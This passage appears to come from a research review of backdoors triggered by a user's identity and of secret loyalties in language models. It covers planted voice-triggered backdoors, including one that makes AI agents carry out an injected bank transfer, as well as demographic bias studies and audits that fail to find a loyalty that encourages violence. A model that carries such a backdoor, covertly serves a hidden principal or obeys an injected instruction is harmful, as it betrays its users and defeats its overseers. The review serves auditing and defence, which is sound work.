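With a ceiling of 100%, this comes to 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, but Garg warns that these values mean little because the floor is so close to the ceiling. The role-played users were written to reveal the attribute, so any method that uses their text will find it. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether there is a user model. Chen and colleagues took the rise in accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but this is weak evidence if the text alone is enough to reach the same score.

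Their test on real people is also inconclusive. After six turns of conversation, the display was right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were aged 18–64 and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have scored at least 82%. In one more informative mistake, the display classified a man as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him, so the probe had correctly identified how the model was treating him.

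Viegas (2024), who helped design the dashboard, asked whether such probes capture attributes of users or only of their words. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", the probe predicts wealth, but it might do so because the car's name is associated with wealth, whoever owns it. Steering doesn't fully resolve this, since steering the model towards "wealthy" might only make it more likely to write about expensive things.

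Later work is more directly relevant to triggers based on a user's job. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an "expertise" vector e by averaging a model's activations over sentences from self-described experts and subtracting the average for novices. A new prompt's score is the component of its activations h along e, h · e / ‖e‖. In three open models, stating a profession that matched the question raised the score for nearly all of the 20 professions tested. Stating the user's race, gender or income also changed the score, although the direction of the differences by race varied between models. Some of these shifts did not show up in the reading level of the answers, so a tester who measured only reading level would have missed them.

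The vector also affected a task that involved no expert user. When Fuentes and Mueller asked the models to judge 111 CVs for an IT job and subtracted the vector, the share of candidates that Llama-3-8B would hire fell from 95% to 41%. The vector apparently represents competence in general, whether the user's or a job applicant's.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to report what a model has inferred about its user. The decoder did better than asking the model directly, and it predicted how the model's behaviour changed when the researchers edited its activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a model's guess at a user's gender back to individual neurons. The model guessed from remarks such as a liking for heavy weights. The researchers had forced it to fill in a gender, so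 the result shows that it can make the inference, but not how often it does so unprompted.

A planted trigger aimed at Norvale employees could rely on the word "Norvale" appearing near a question about pay, without the model representing who the user is. Such a trigger might also fire for a customer who complains about Norvale's prices and then asks about her own salary, and it might miss an employee who names only her department. A trigger based on the model's representation of the user's employer would distinguish these two people correctly and would be harder to notice.

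### Who supplies the trigger, and who knows about it

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts backdoors by who triggers them. In the traditional case, the attacker triggers the backdoor by sending the model a code word, and the victim is the company that runs the model. In the other case, an ordinary user triggers it unknowingly and is also the victim. In the paper's example, a user asks a question that mentions Trump, and the model responds with propaganda. Anyone can trigger that backdoor by raising the topic, but with an identity trigger, a fact about the user both activates the payload and selects the victim.

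A user can also know about an identity trigger and want it to fire. For example, an insider could plant a backdoor that hands over confidential files to anyone who claims to be a particular director, so that the claim works as a password. The Norvale employee, by contrast, doesn't know that naming her employer changes the advice, and she has no reason to hide where she works.

The trigger may be a named individual, a group or a trait. If it is one person, everyone else is a clean case, and testing is hard because that person is rare among the users. A group such as Norvale's staff or software engineers gives the tester more people to test with, but it may be unclear whether contractors and former employees count as members. A trait can be a matter of degree. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' model organisms is triggered when the user expresses racist views, and the probability rises with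 how extreme the prompt is, so a mild remark usually has no effect. Another responds romantically when the user shows acute emotional distress. The yes-or-no condition P(x) = 1 fits such triggers poorly, and a tester who tries only mild versions may miss the backdoor.

In all these cases the attacker can be absent when the backdoor activates, because the target supplies the trigger every time they use the product. Most earlier audio backdoors required someone to play a sound or alter the recording while the victim was using the system. Krčo and colleagues instead assume an attacker who can tamper with the model once, during fine-tuning, and never sees or influences what the target later says to it.

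Filters that search the input for something odd also have little to work with. ONION, a defence that Wang and colleagues describe, removes one word at a time and measures how much more natural the text becomes:

s_i = PPL(x) − PPL(x without word i),

where PPL is perplexity, the measure of unpredictability from the gibberish experiments. A rare code word gets a high score, and the filter deletes it. "I work at Norvale and they've offered me a new contract" contains no such word. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between older triggers made of rare tokens and semantic ones. A filter could delete every mention of an employer, but the assistant would then give worse advice to everyone. With a voice, the words can be identical to what any other user might say.

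### A backdoor that fires on one person's voice

Krčo and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of a backdoor tied to a single person. They planted backdoors in speech models so that the ordinary speech of one target, such as the actor Judi Dench, would trigger the payload. In the basic version, the model transcribes whatever the target says as "I am hacked" and transcribes everyone else normally. For testing, they used 190 real clips of Dench from recording sessions not used in training, so the model could not succeed by recognising a particular room or microphone.

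Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers, and the two Qwen models are language models that accept audio. Krčo and colleagues checked for side effects using FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences. The word error rate is roughly the share of words a model gets wrong.

| Model | Fires on Dench | Fires on other speakers | Fires on FLEURS | FLEURS word error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
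| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

These are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For Whisper-medium, the success rate had a standard deviation of 14 points. The Parakeet backdoor would be hard to notice in use, but the Qwen backdoors would be easier to notice because they fired on roughly a fifth (7B) and a quarter (3B) of the FLEURS sentences, none of which came from Dench.

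Dench was also an unusually easy target. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor fired on 49.9% of clips for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. On a larger version of Whisper, the rates for the same four people were between 71% and 96%. All five targets are actors from one collection of celebrity recordings, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on less distinctive voices or on speakers of other languages.

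The success rate for Dench fell only to 81% with additive noise and 84% with moderate echo. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut it to 53%, and results varied widely between runs, so some of the backdoors seem to rely on parts of the voice that a phone call removes.

Krčo and colleagues also tested speakers whose voices resembled each target's, using 20 clips from each of 16 speakers. The Whisper-medium backdoor for Naomi Watts activated on 10.9% of clips from the speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and 10 of the 16 activated it at least once. There were almost no such errors for Michael Sheen. Measured similarity did not reliably predict which speakers would activate a backdoor.

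The group averages don't show how unevenly the errors are spread across speakers. In the larger Whisper model, the Dench backdoor fired on 22 clips from speakers with her accent, about 7% of the group's clips. All 22 came from two people, and they made up more than half of those two speakers' clips. Complaints from users like these might be the first sign of a backdoor aimed at someone else. A tester without recordings of the target could also find a voice backdoor by trying many voices, although this would probably fail for a target like Sheen.

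**Changing what the target says.** A second payload reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing a "not", and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. This is harder to learn because the right change depends on what the speaker said. The backdoored model made the change in 35.0% of the Dench clips where it was possible, while a model without the backdoor did so by accident in 3.4%. The backdoored model also became noticeably less accurate at transcription, and its FLEURS error rate rose to 19.7%.

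A third payload ended the transcript with an instruction to transfer $5,000, and the transcript then went to an AI agent with access to a simulated bank account. The backdoored Whisper-medium inserted the instruction for 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's. When the instruction was present, Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time and Claude Opus 82.3%, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet in between. Together, these rates imply that roughly 45% to 77% of Dench's clips would lead to a transfer, depending on the agent. The agents had no backdoor. They received the instruction as part of the user's message and had no recording to check it against.

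In this case, the payload is visible in the transcript as a request that the speaker never made. But a reader can't tell from the transcript why the request appears for her and not for her colleagues.

Krčo and colleagues compared the internal activations of two differently trained versions of the Dench backdoor in Whisper-medium. In both versions, a linear probe on the last layer of the encoder (the part of Whisper that processes sound) could distinguish Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. In one version, her identity accounted for 72% of the variation along the direction in which the encoder's activations varied most. In the other, it accounted for less than 1%. An auditor who looked for an unusually prominent speaker would find the first backdoor and miss the second, although both fired at similar rates. Because both versions had been trained on Dench's voice, the probe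 result doesn't show how readable her identity was in the original Whisper.

To test whether the backdoor used this information, the researchers took 16 clips on which only the version with the prominent signal fired. They copied the activations of a single late encoder layer from that version into the other, which then produced the payload on 12 of the 16 clips. Copying the activations of any one layer after the first few in the opposite direction stopped the backdoor. The encoder's activations therefore cause this backdoor to fire. The version without the prominent signal must use some other route, which the researchers did not trace.

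Clean fine-tuning, which here means further training on ordinary speech, almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium. The backdoor's success rate fell from 55.4% to 2.3% or less for Dev Patel and from 66.4% to zero for Naomi Watts, even when the new data contained no speech by the target. Fine-tuning was less effective on the Qwen 3B model. Training on speeches from the European Parliament lowered the rate for Watts only from 50.9% to 45.7%, and training on other celebrities' speech lowered it to 30.2%. The rate reached zero when the data included Watts's own speech with correct transcripts. An owner who doesn't know the target can't deliberately include that person's speech, and the owner of the Norvale assistant faces the same difficulty. The experiment had only two targets, so it can't show why Patel's backdoor was easier to remove than Watts's. The results were also measured straight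 after training, so the backdoor might still return later, as happened in the sleeper-agent replication.

**Voice anonymisation.** Software that disguises a speaker's voice before the model receives it also worked when the attacker had not prepared for it. A method that shifts the frequencies of the original recording cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13%, and one that generates a new recording of the same words in a different voice cut it to below 1%. When the attacker had prepared for these tools during training, the rates rose to between 53% and 99%. Those figures cover only the targets' own disguised clips, so they don't show whether the model was recognising the targets or had simply learned to react to the anonymiser. If it had learned to react to the anonymiser, the backdoor would also fire on many other people whose voices had gone through the same software.

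### The user and the principal

The person who triggers a backdoor can be different from the person it benefits. An agent's principal is usually the person it openly represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) uses the word this way for an AI agent that must stay loyal to one person while dealing with others who push back. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use "principal" for a hidden beneficiary. A model has a *secret loyalty* if it advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users.

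If Norvale had planted the backdoor in the job-advice assistant, the employee would be the user and Norvale would be the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the trigger is a user who holds extreme views, and the principal is a politician. Krčo and colleagues' backdoors have a target but no principal in this sense. The attacker may profit from the bank transfer, but the speech model has only learned to add a sentence when Dench speaks.

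A model can also favour someone regardless of who is asking. The summary *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025, Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, Musk's company xAI, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Under the summary's definition, a secret loyalty must be caused on purpose. If xAI's account is right, Grok was therefore not secretly loyal, but users could not have known from its answers whether the behaviour was intended.

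An auditor who confuses the principal, the person the model is secretly loyal to, with the users whose identity triggers the backdoor would run the wrong tests. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if one counts every insider with access to training. An auditor could work through a list of that size. But each principal may have a different set of triggering users, and no comparable list of those users exists.

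### Fixed triggers and secret loyalties on one map

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. The first, which they call activation breadth, is the range of situations that trigger the loyalty. At the narrow end, the model needs a particular password or signal, and at the broad end, it assesses every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The second axis is how freely the model chooses its actions. At one end, it produces a fixed output that the attacker specified, and at the other, it decides for itself what would best serve the principal.

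The gibberish backdoor has a narrow condition and a narrow output, since one string triggers one kind of text. The "I am hacked" backdoor is similar, since it responds to a single person with a fixed phrase. The output of a backdoor that reverses a sentence's meaning is slightly more varied because the edit depends on the sentence, but the attacker still chose the kind of edit. The Norvale assistant has a broader condition, which covers many people and many ways of revealing where they work, and it has to adapt its bad advice to each offer.

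*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un that behaves normally on 99% of queries but slants its answers towards North Korea's view when the subject is the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The trigger is a topic, and the model chooses its own words. In the most extreme case, a model pursues a hidden goal all the time and needs no password. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists this attack among the three that most concern its author.

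A user's identity can matter for both narrow and broad loyalties, but in different ways. For a narrow loyalty, an attacker has to choose the person or group and build the condition into the training. A model with a broad loyalty to Norvale might infer on its own that an employee asking about pay is an opportunity to save the company money. It would then treat Norvale's staff differently even if its training data never mentioned them, and a search of that data for the trigger would find nothing. Researchers have so far built only relatively narrow loyalties, and Kwon and colleagues' summary lists as an open question whether current methods can produce broader ones.

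## Do models with no planted backdoor already treat users differently?

Suppose a tester finds that the job-advice assistant gives Norvale's employees slightly worse advice than it gives other users. This alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because language models with no known backdoor also change their answers according to the user's apparent race, gender, age or education. A tester needs to know how large these differences usually are before treating one as suspicious.

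### Real conversations followed by identical questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, a collection that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other details. They added a question from the user to the end of each conversation, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache, and kept each question's wording the same across conversations. They used 100 or slightly more questions in each of five areas: medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. They designed the questions so that the right answer never depended on the user's identity.

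The models were a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the model's probability of answering "Yes" relative to "No". For salaries, they asked the model for a single number. They counted a question as sensitive to gender, for example, if the answers to women and men differed with p < 0.05, which would happen by chance for about 5% of questions. In some areas, more than half of the questions were sensitive to whether the user was Black or White, or a woman or a man.

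Most of these differences were small. The average gap in recommended salary between any two groups Kearney and colleagues compared was at most a little over $400 a year. The differences also did not always disadvantage the groups one might expect. Both models were more likely to recommend a doctor to users from most non-White groups than to White users with the same symptoms, and Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men. Older users received less encouragement to see a doctor and lower salary recommendations.

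The share of sensitive questions is probably higher than in ordinary use. For the medical and legal areas, the researchers picked the questions each model was least certain about, where a small influence changes the answer most. The conversations also differed in more than the user's identity. Some PRISM participants were told to discuss their values or a controversial subject, and some may have stated their identity outright. If a model gives a more conservative answer to an older user, it may be responding to opinions the user expressed earlier, without inferring anything about age.

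### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Other researchers control the clue more tightly by writing it themselves. *Safer for Whom?* summarises one such study, by Poole-Dayan and co-authors, which put a short user profile before each factual question. Models answered less accurately when the profile described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. But few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

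Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how a user's stated identity and dialect affect the responses of two models. They gave the models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Two other versions had no biography, but the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The last version used standard English and no biography.

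Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who claimed to be Black than users who claimed to be White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse users who claimed to be Singaporean. In the statistical analysis, refusals fell to almost zero when prompts indicated the user's identity through dialect instead of a biography. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training teaches models to respond to identity words but not to dialect.

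Their counts suggest that most of the drop in refusals came from leaving out the biography, not from the dialect. About 98% of the responses they classed as refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. With roughly 2,200 prompts per version, Gemma evaded 630 times (29%) when the user claimed to be Black, and 848 times across the White and Singaporean biographies combined (an average of 19%). Without a biography, it evaded 116 times (5%) with African American dialect, 95 times (4%) with plain standard English and 16 times (under 1%) with Singlish, so it evaded African American dialect no less often than standard English. The gap between the Black and White biographies is more convincing evidence of different treatment, because only one word differs between them.

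Answers were also slightly less negative for users who claimed to be Black or Singaporean than for White users, but slightly more negative for users who wrote in either of the two dialects. These differences were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a tester who tried only stated identity or only dialect would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these cues produced racial differences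 in opposite directions.

The researchers also measured how much each clue to a user's race shifted the answers compared with a prompt that had no clue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of clue was the same, but the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different kinds of clue. The kind of clue therefore affected the answers more than the user's race did.

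Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, to check whether they had detected the clues. The table shows how often the model guessed "Black" when the prompt contained a clue that the user was Black. The ranges cover different lists of names.

| Clue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
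| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Some of the earlier conversations came from PRISM, which Kearney and colleagues had used. The low figure in the last row suggests that many of the differences they found came from what people had talked about, not from inferences about race. This isn't certain, because the models differ and a model's stated guess may not match what it represents internally. But the result for the third model, OLMo2-7B, also supports this reading. It never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed either other model's answers. A model can treat a group differently because of how its members write, even if it doesn't represent the group.

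Conversation history is also the most realistic of these clues, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), because it is present whenever a user has already sent a message. A tester must therefore choose between a stated identity, which the model will certainly detect, and a conversation that resembles real use but introduces many other differences.

### The same knowledge, different answers

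A model that gives some users less accurate answers may have failed to retrieve the right fact, or retrieved it and answered differently anyway. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tried to separate these possibilities in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to choose between a true answer and a plausible false one for 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Before each question, the user stated one of 18 identities, such as a Muslim, an unemployed person or a senior citizen. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities, or about 30 questions.

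To test whether the model's activations encoded the correct answer, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on its attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. A probe can succeed even when the model goes on to choose the false answer. The average accuracy of the ten best heads was 86–87% for every identity. The coefficient of variation across identities (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.33% for the probes and 1.12% for the model's answers.

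The researchers conclude that a stated identity changes which answer the model gives, but not the facts it represents internally. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Averaging over ten heads smooths out some variation, so the probes' scores should be steadier anyway. The probes could also score 86% for two identities while making mistakes on different questions. And the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so they haven't shown where in the network the identity has its effect. If they are right, though, an auditor who checked only whether the model still represented the correct facts would find nothing wrong, even for users who were getting worse answers.

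The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as

PB = (1/n) Σ_i |s_i − s̄|,

where s_i is the model's score for identity i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of identities. For Llama 3.3, this average deviation was 0.9 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 0.35 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. For gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was 1.5 points on TruthfulQA and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro.

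### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

The differences so far are mostly small and have no obvious beneficiary. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes one that looks more like a planted backdoor. It reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The condition was usually about who the code was for, which makes it similar to the Norvale trigger.

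The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and a basic instruction telling the model it was an assistant that generates code. They then extended the instruction with phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, which gave 30,250 answers per model. They ran the model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

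With no added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, and relative to the baseline it is

(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 0.43,

or about 43%. CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Another language model judged the code, scoring each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check the judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were actually vulnerable with the share of vulnerable answers the judge caught.) Its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect itself. Errors that were equally common in every configuration would make a real difference look smaller, but the judge could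 create a false difference if it reacted to a word like "Tibet" in the code. A sample of 85 answers, fewer than one per configuration, can't rule this out.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most extreme results. CrowdStrike's report gives 27.2% for one very specific combination, Tibet with an industrial control system, but no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system. Uren assumes those were lower.

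The number of configurations makes this criticism more serious. Each one produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline. If the answers are independent and the baseline also used 250, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if the combination had been chosen in advance, but among 120 modified configurations, we'd expect three or four to differ from the baseline by this much even if none of the phrases had any effect. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code in general. This would be stronger evidence if it pools many configurations, but the report doesn't give the rates.

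Press accounts from two months earlier add to the uncertainty. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23%, while CrowdStrike's later report gives 19% without explaining the change. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a rate of 42.1% for code requested on behalf of Islamic State, but the model refused 61% of those requests, which left much less code to score.

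In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, to write code for eight sectors such as energy, defence and nuclear power, using prompts with no political content. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, and no sector differed significantly from the baseline. This is weak evidence that "Tibet" mattered more than "industrial control system" in CrowdStrike's result. But DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and each sector's comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more, which is larger than the rise CrowdStrike reported.

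CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the party's values led it to associate these groups with something negative, and that this association spread to its programming. This would be a case of the emergent misalignment that Saxena studied with bad medical advice. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It advertises its security products on the same page, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI-written code, although the explanation it favors is less alarming than deliberate training would be.

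### Adaptation, bias and sabotage

To decide whether an answer should depend on who is asking, Zhang and colleagues check whether removing the user's identity would change the facts, rules or constraints needed to answer the question. It would for the earlier question about iron intake, but not for a full-time worker's question about whether Americans are working longer hours than they used to. Even when identity doesn't change what is needed to answer, it can reasonably affect the presentation. For example, a model might explain the same answer more simply to a high-school student than to someone with a PhD.

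This test is less helpful when the identity is relevant and the model misuses it. A Norvale employee who asks about a pay offer should get advice that takes her employer into account, since Norvale may have a fixed pay scale. Her answer can therefore legitimately differ from other people's, and a tester has to judge whether the advice serves her. Code for a Tibetan control system is easier to judge because nothing about Tibet justifies weaker security.

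Tonneau and colleagues use the word *bias* for differences between groups where group membership should not affect the outcome, whatever the cause. Sabotage also requires that someone made the model serve a group badly on purpose. If the Tibet result is real, it could be sabotage, a side effect of political training, or a result of the model learning from poorer code written in similar contexts. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise figure than 27.2%, but they would not show which of these causes produced it, because any of them could.

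Others still saw a hostile purpose in the finding. A policy brief by the think tank FDD (2025) presents it as part of a threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", and Uren quotes a US congressman who took it as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any available tool against the United States.

It is easier to argue that DeepSeek-R1's refusals are intentional than that its insecure code is. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan in its reasoning. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives a developer a clear reason to train a model to avoid the subject, but no such rule requires insecure code. The refusals alone would not support this argument, which depends on what is known about Chinese law and the developer's situation.

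### What a tester should compare against

A tester who assumes that a clean model treats everyone alike will raise many false alarms. With enough conversations, even a $400 difference in recommended salary becomes statistically significant. The tester should instead ask whether Norvale's employees stand out from comparable groups. Let r_g be the rate of bad advice for employees of firm g, and r̄ the average rate across firms. The difference for each firm is

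d_g = r_g − r̄.

The tester can then compare Norvale's d with the values for many similar firms. If those values typically vary by 3 percentage points, a gap of 4 points for Norvale is unremarkable, while a gap of 30 points warrants investigation. This comparison takes many more conversations than testing Norvale alone.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran made this kind of comparison by adding two sectors that are not critical infrastructure, online shopping and online education. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the code for these sectors, close to the 11.4% for the original eight, so the small shift from the neutral prompts, if it was real, was not specific to critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike's tests included a similar control, "based in the USA", but without its results readers can't tell whether Tibet stands out from other places.

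A second model can also serve as a reference, since an attacker is unlikely to have planted the same backdoor in both, but a difference that appears in only one model may still be ordinary bias. Kearney and colleagues found that the biases of Llama 3 and Qwen3 towards different groups correlated at 0.68 for medical advice and 0.81 for political facts. For legal questions the correlation was −0.52, so groups that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other.

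Clean models already show differences of a few percentage points between users. A backdoor that fires on nearly every triggered input, like the one for Judi Dench's voice, would be obvious by comparison. It would be hard to distinguish those differences from a backdoor that made bad advice to Norvale's staff only 4 points more likely, though across thousands of employees such a backdoor could still save the company money.

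## Can tests from the outside find a trigger tied to identity?

A tester with black-box access can check whether the Norvale assistant's advice depends on the user's employer. In a *matched test*, the tester sends the same requests under different identities and compares the answers. One set might open with "I work at Norvale" and another with "I work at Calder", a similar firm. Everything else stays the same, including the wording of that sentence and its place in the prompt. Otherwise the answers could differ because of the kind of clue, which in the studies of race and dialect often mattered more than the identity it signalled.

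The requests must also give the payload a chance to appear. A backdoored model will still give a Norvale employee a good soup recipe, and Haselhorst and colleagues' trigger needed both a federal employee and a question about policy. The grader, whether a person or another language model, should not see the user's identity, because a grader who knows that the user works at Norvale may look harder for faults. The tester can replace the firm's name with a placeholder before grading.

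### How many answers a matched test needs

A gap between two identities may be due to chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of bad answers under the two identities, the tester needs roughly this many answers for each:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

z_α sets how often the test reports a difference when the two rates are equal, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. z_β sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

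CrowdStrike's rates of insecure code from DeepSeek-R1, 19% at baseline and 27.2% for a Tibetan industrial control system, give

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410.

That is enough for one comparison chosen in advance, but not for all 120 of CrowdStrike's, because some would look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to about 0.04%, which raises z_α to 3.53 and n to about 1,000. With CrowdStrike's 250 answers per prompt, a real difference of this size would pass the corrected threshold only about 9% of the time.

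The table gives rough figures for this case and for two invented ones, in which employees of other firms get bad advice 5% of the time.

| Rates of bad answers | Answers per identity, one comparison | Answers per identity, 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 35% | 24 | 60 |
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 5% and 9% | 640 | 1,550 |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Five answers to the same request tell a tester less than single answers to five different requests, so it is better to write more requests than to repeat a few. Comparing each request with itself can also save work. Let b be the share of requests that get a bad answer only under the first identity, and c the share that get one only under the second. The number of matched pairs needed is then

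n = (z_α + z_β)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If the two answers to a request are unrelated, the test again needs 410 pairs. But some requests are hard whoever asks, which makes the two answers related. If b is 13.2% and c is 5%, the overall rates can still be 27.2% and 19%, and about 205 pairs are enough.

A few dozen answers would reveal a reliable backdoor if the tester tried the right identity. But there is no formula for finding that identity, and trying every possible one is rarely practical.

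### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger measured how much partial knowledge of a backdoor helps an auditor. Their trigger is evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would favour a particular politician. The payload is encouragement to act on those views, even through violence or sabotage. They planted this backdoor in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, using 60,237 synthetic conversations. Some conversations demonstrated the loyalty, and others were counterexamples in which the model refused because the user had no extreme views or supported a different politician.

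They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model without the counterexamples. The table shows how each model behaved in new conversations written by a language model that wrote none of the training data.

| Model | Fires when it should | Doesn't fire without the extreme views | Doesn't fire for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
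| 7B, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

A language model judged these conversations. When Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with five, all of them false alarms, so the true firing rates are probably a little lower.

The counterexamples make the backdoor harder to detect because they teach the model not to fire on near misses. The model trained without them fired in 39% of conversations in which the user's extreme views were directed against the politician. It also fired for other politicians, mostly those who resembled the intended one. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one such politician, but in none of 11 about another. A tester who tried roughly the right kind of user would have a fair chance of noticing this model's backdoor. With the other three models, the tester would need to get both the user and the politician right.

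Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge, using the same five techniques at each level. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of its answer for it, or wrote the beginning of a hidden scratchpad for it to continue. They also had it continue raw text without the chat format, or let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They tried ten prompts per technique three times each, for a total of 150 attempts per model and level. The table shows the share of attempts that exposed the loyalty.

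| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the trigger and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

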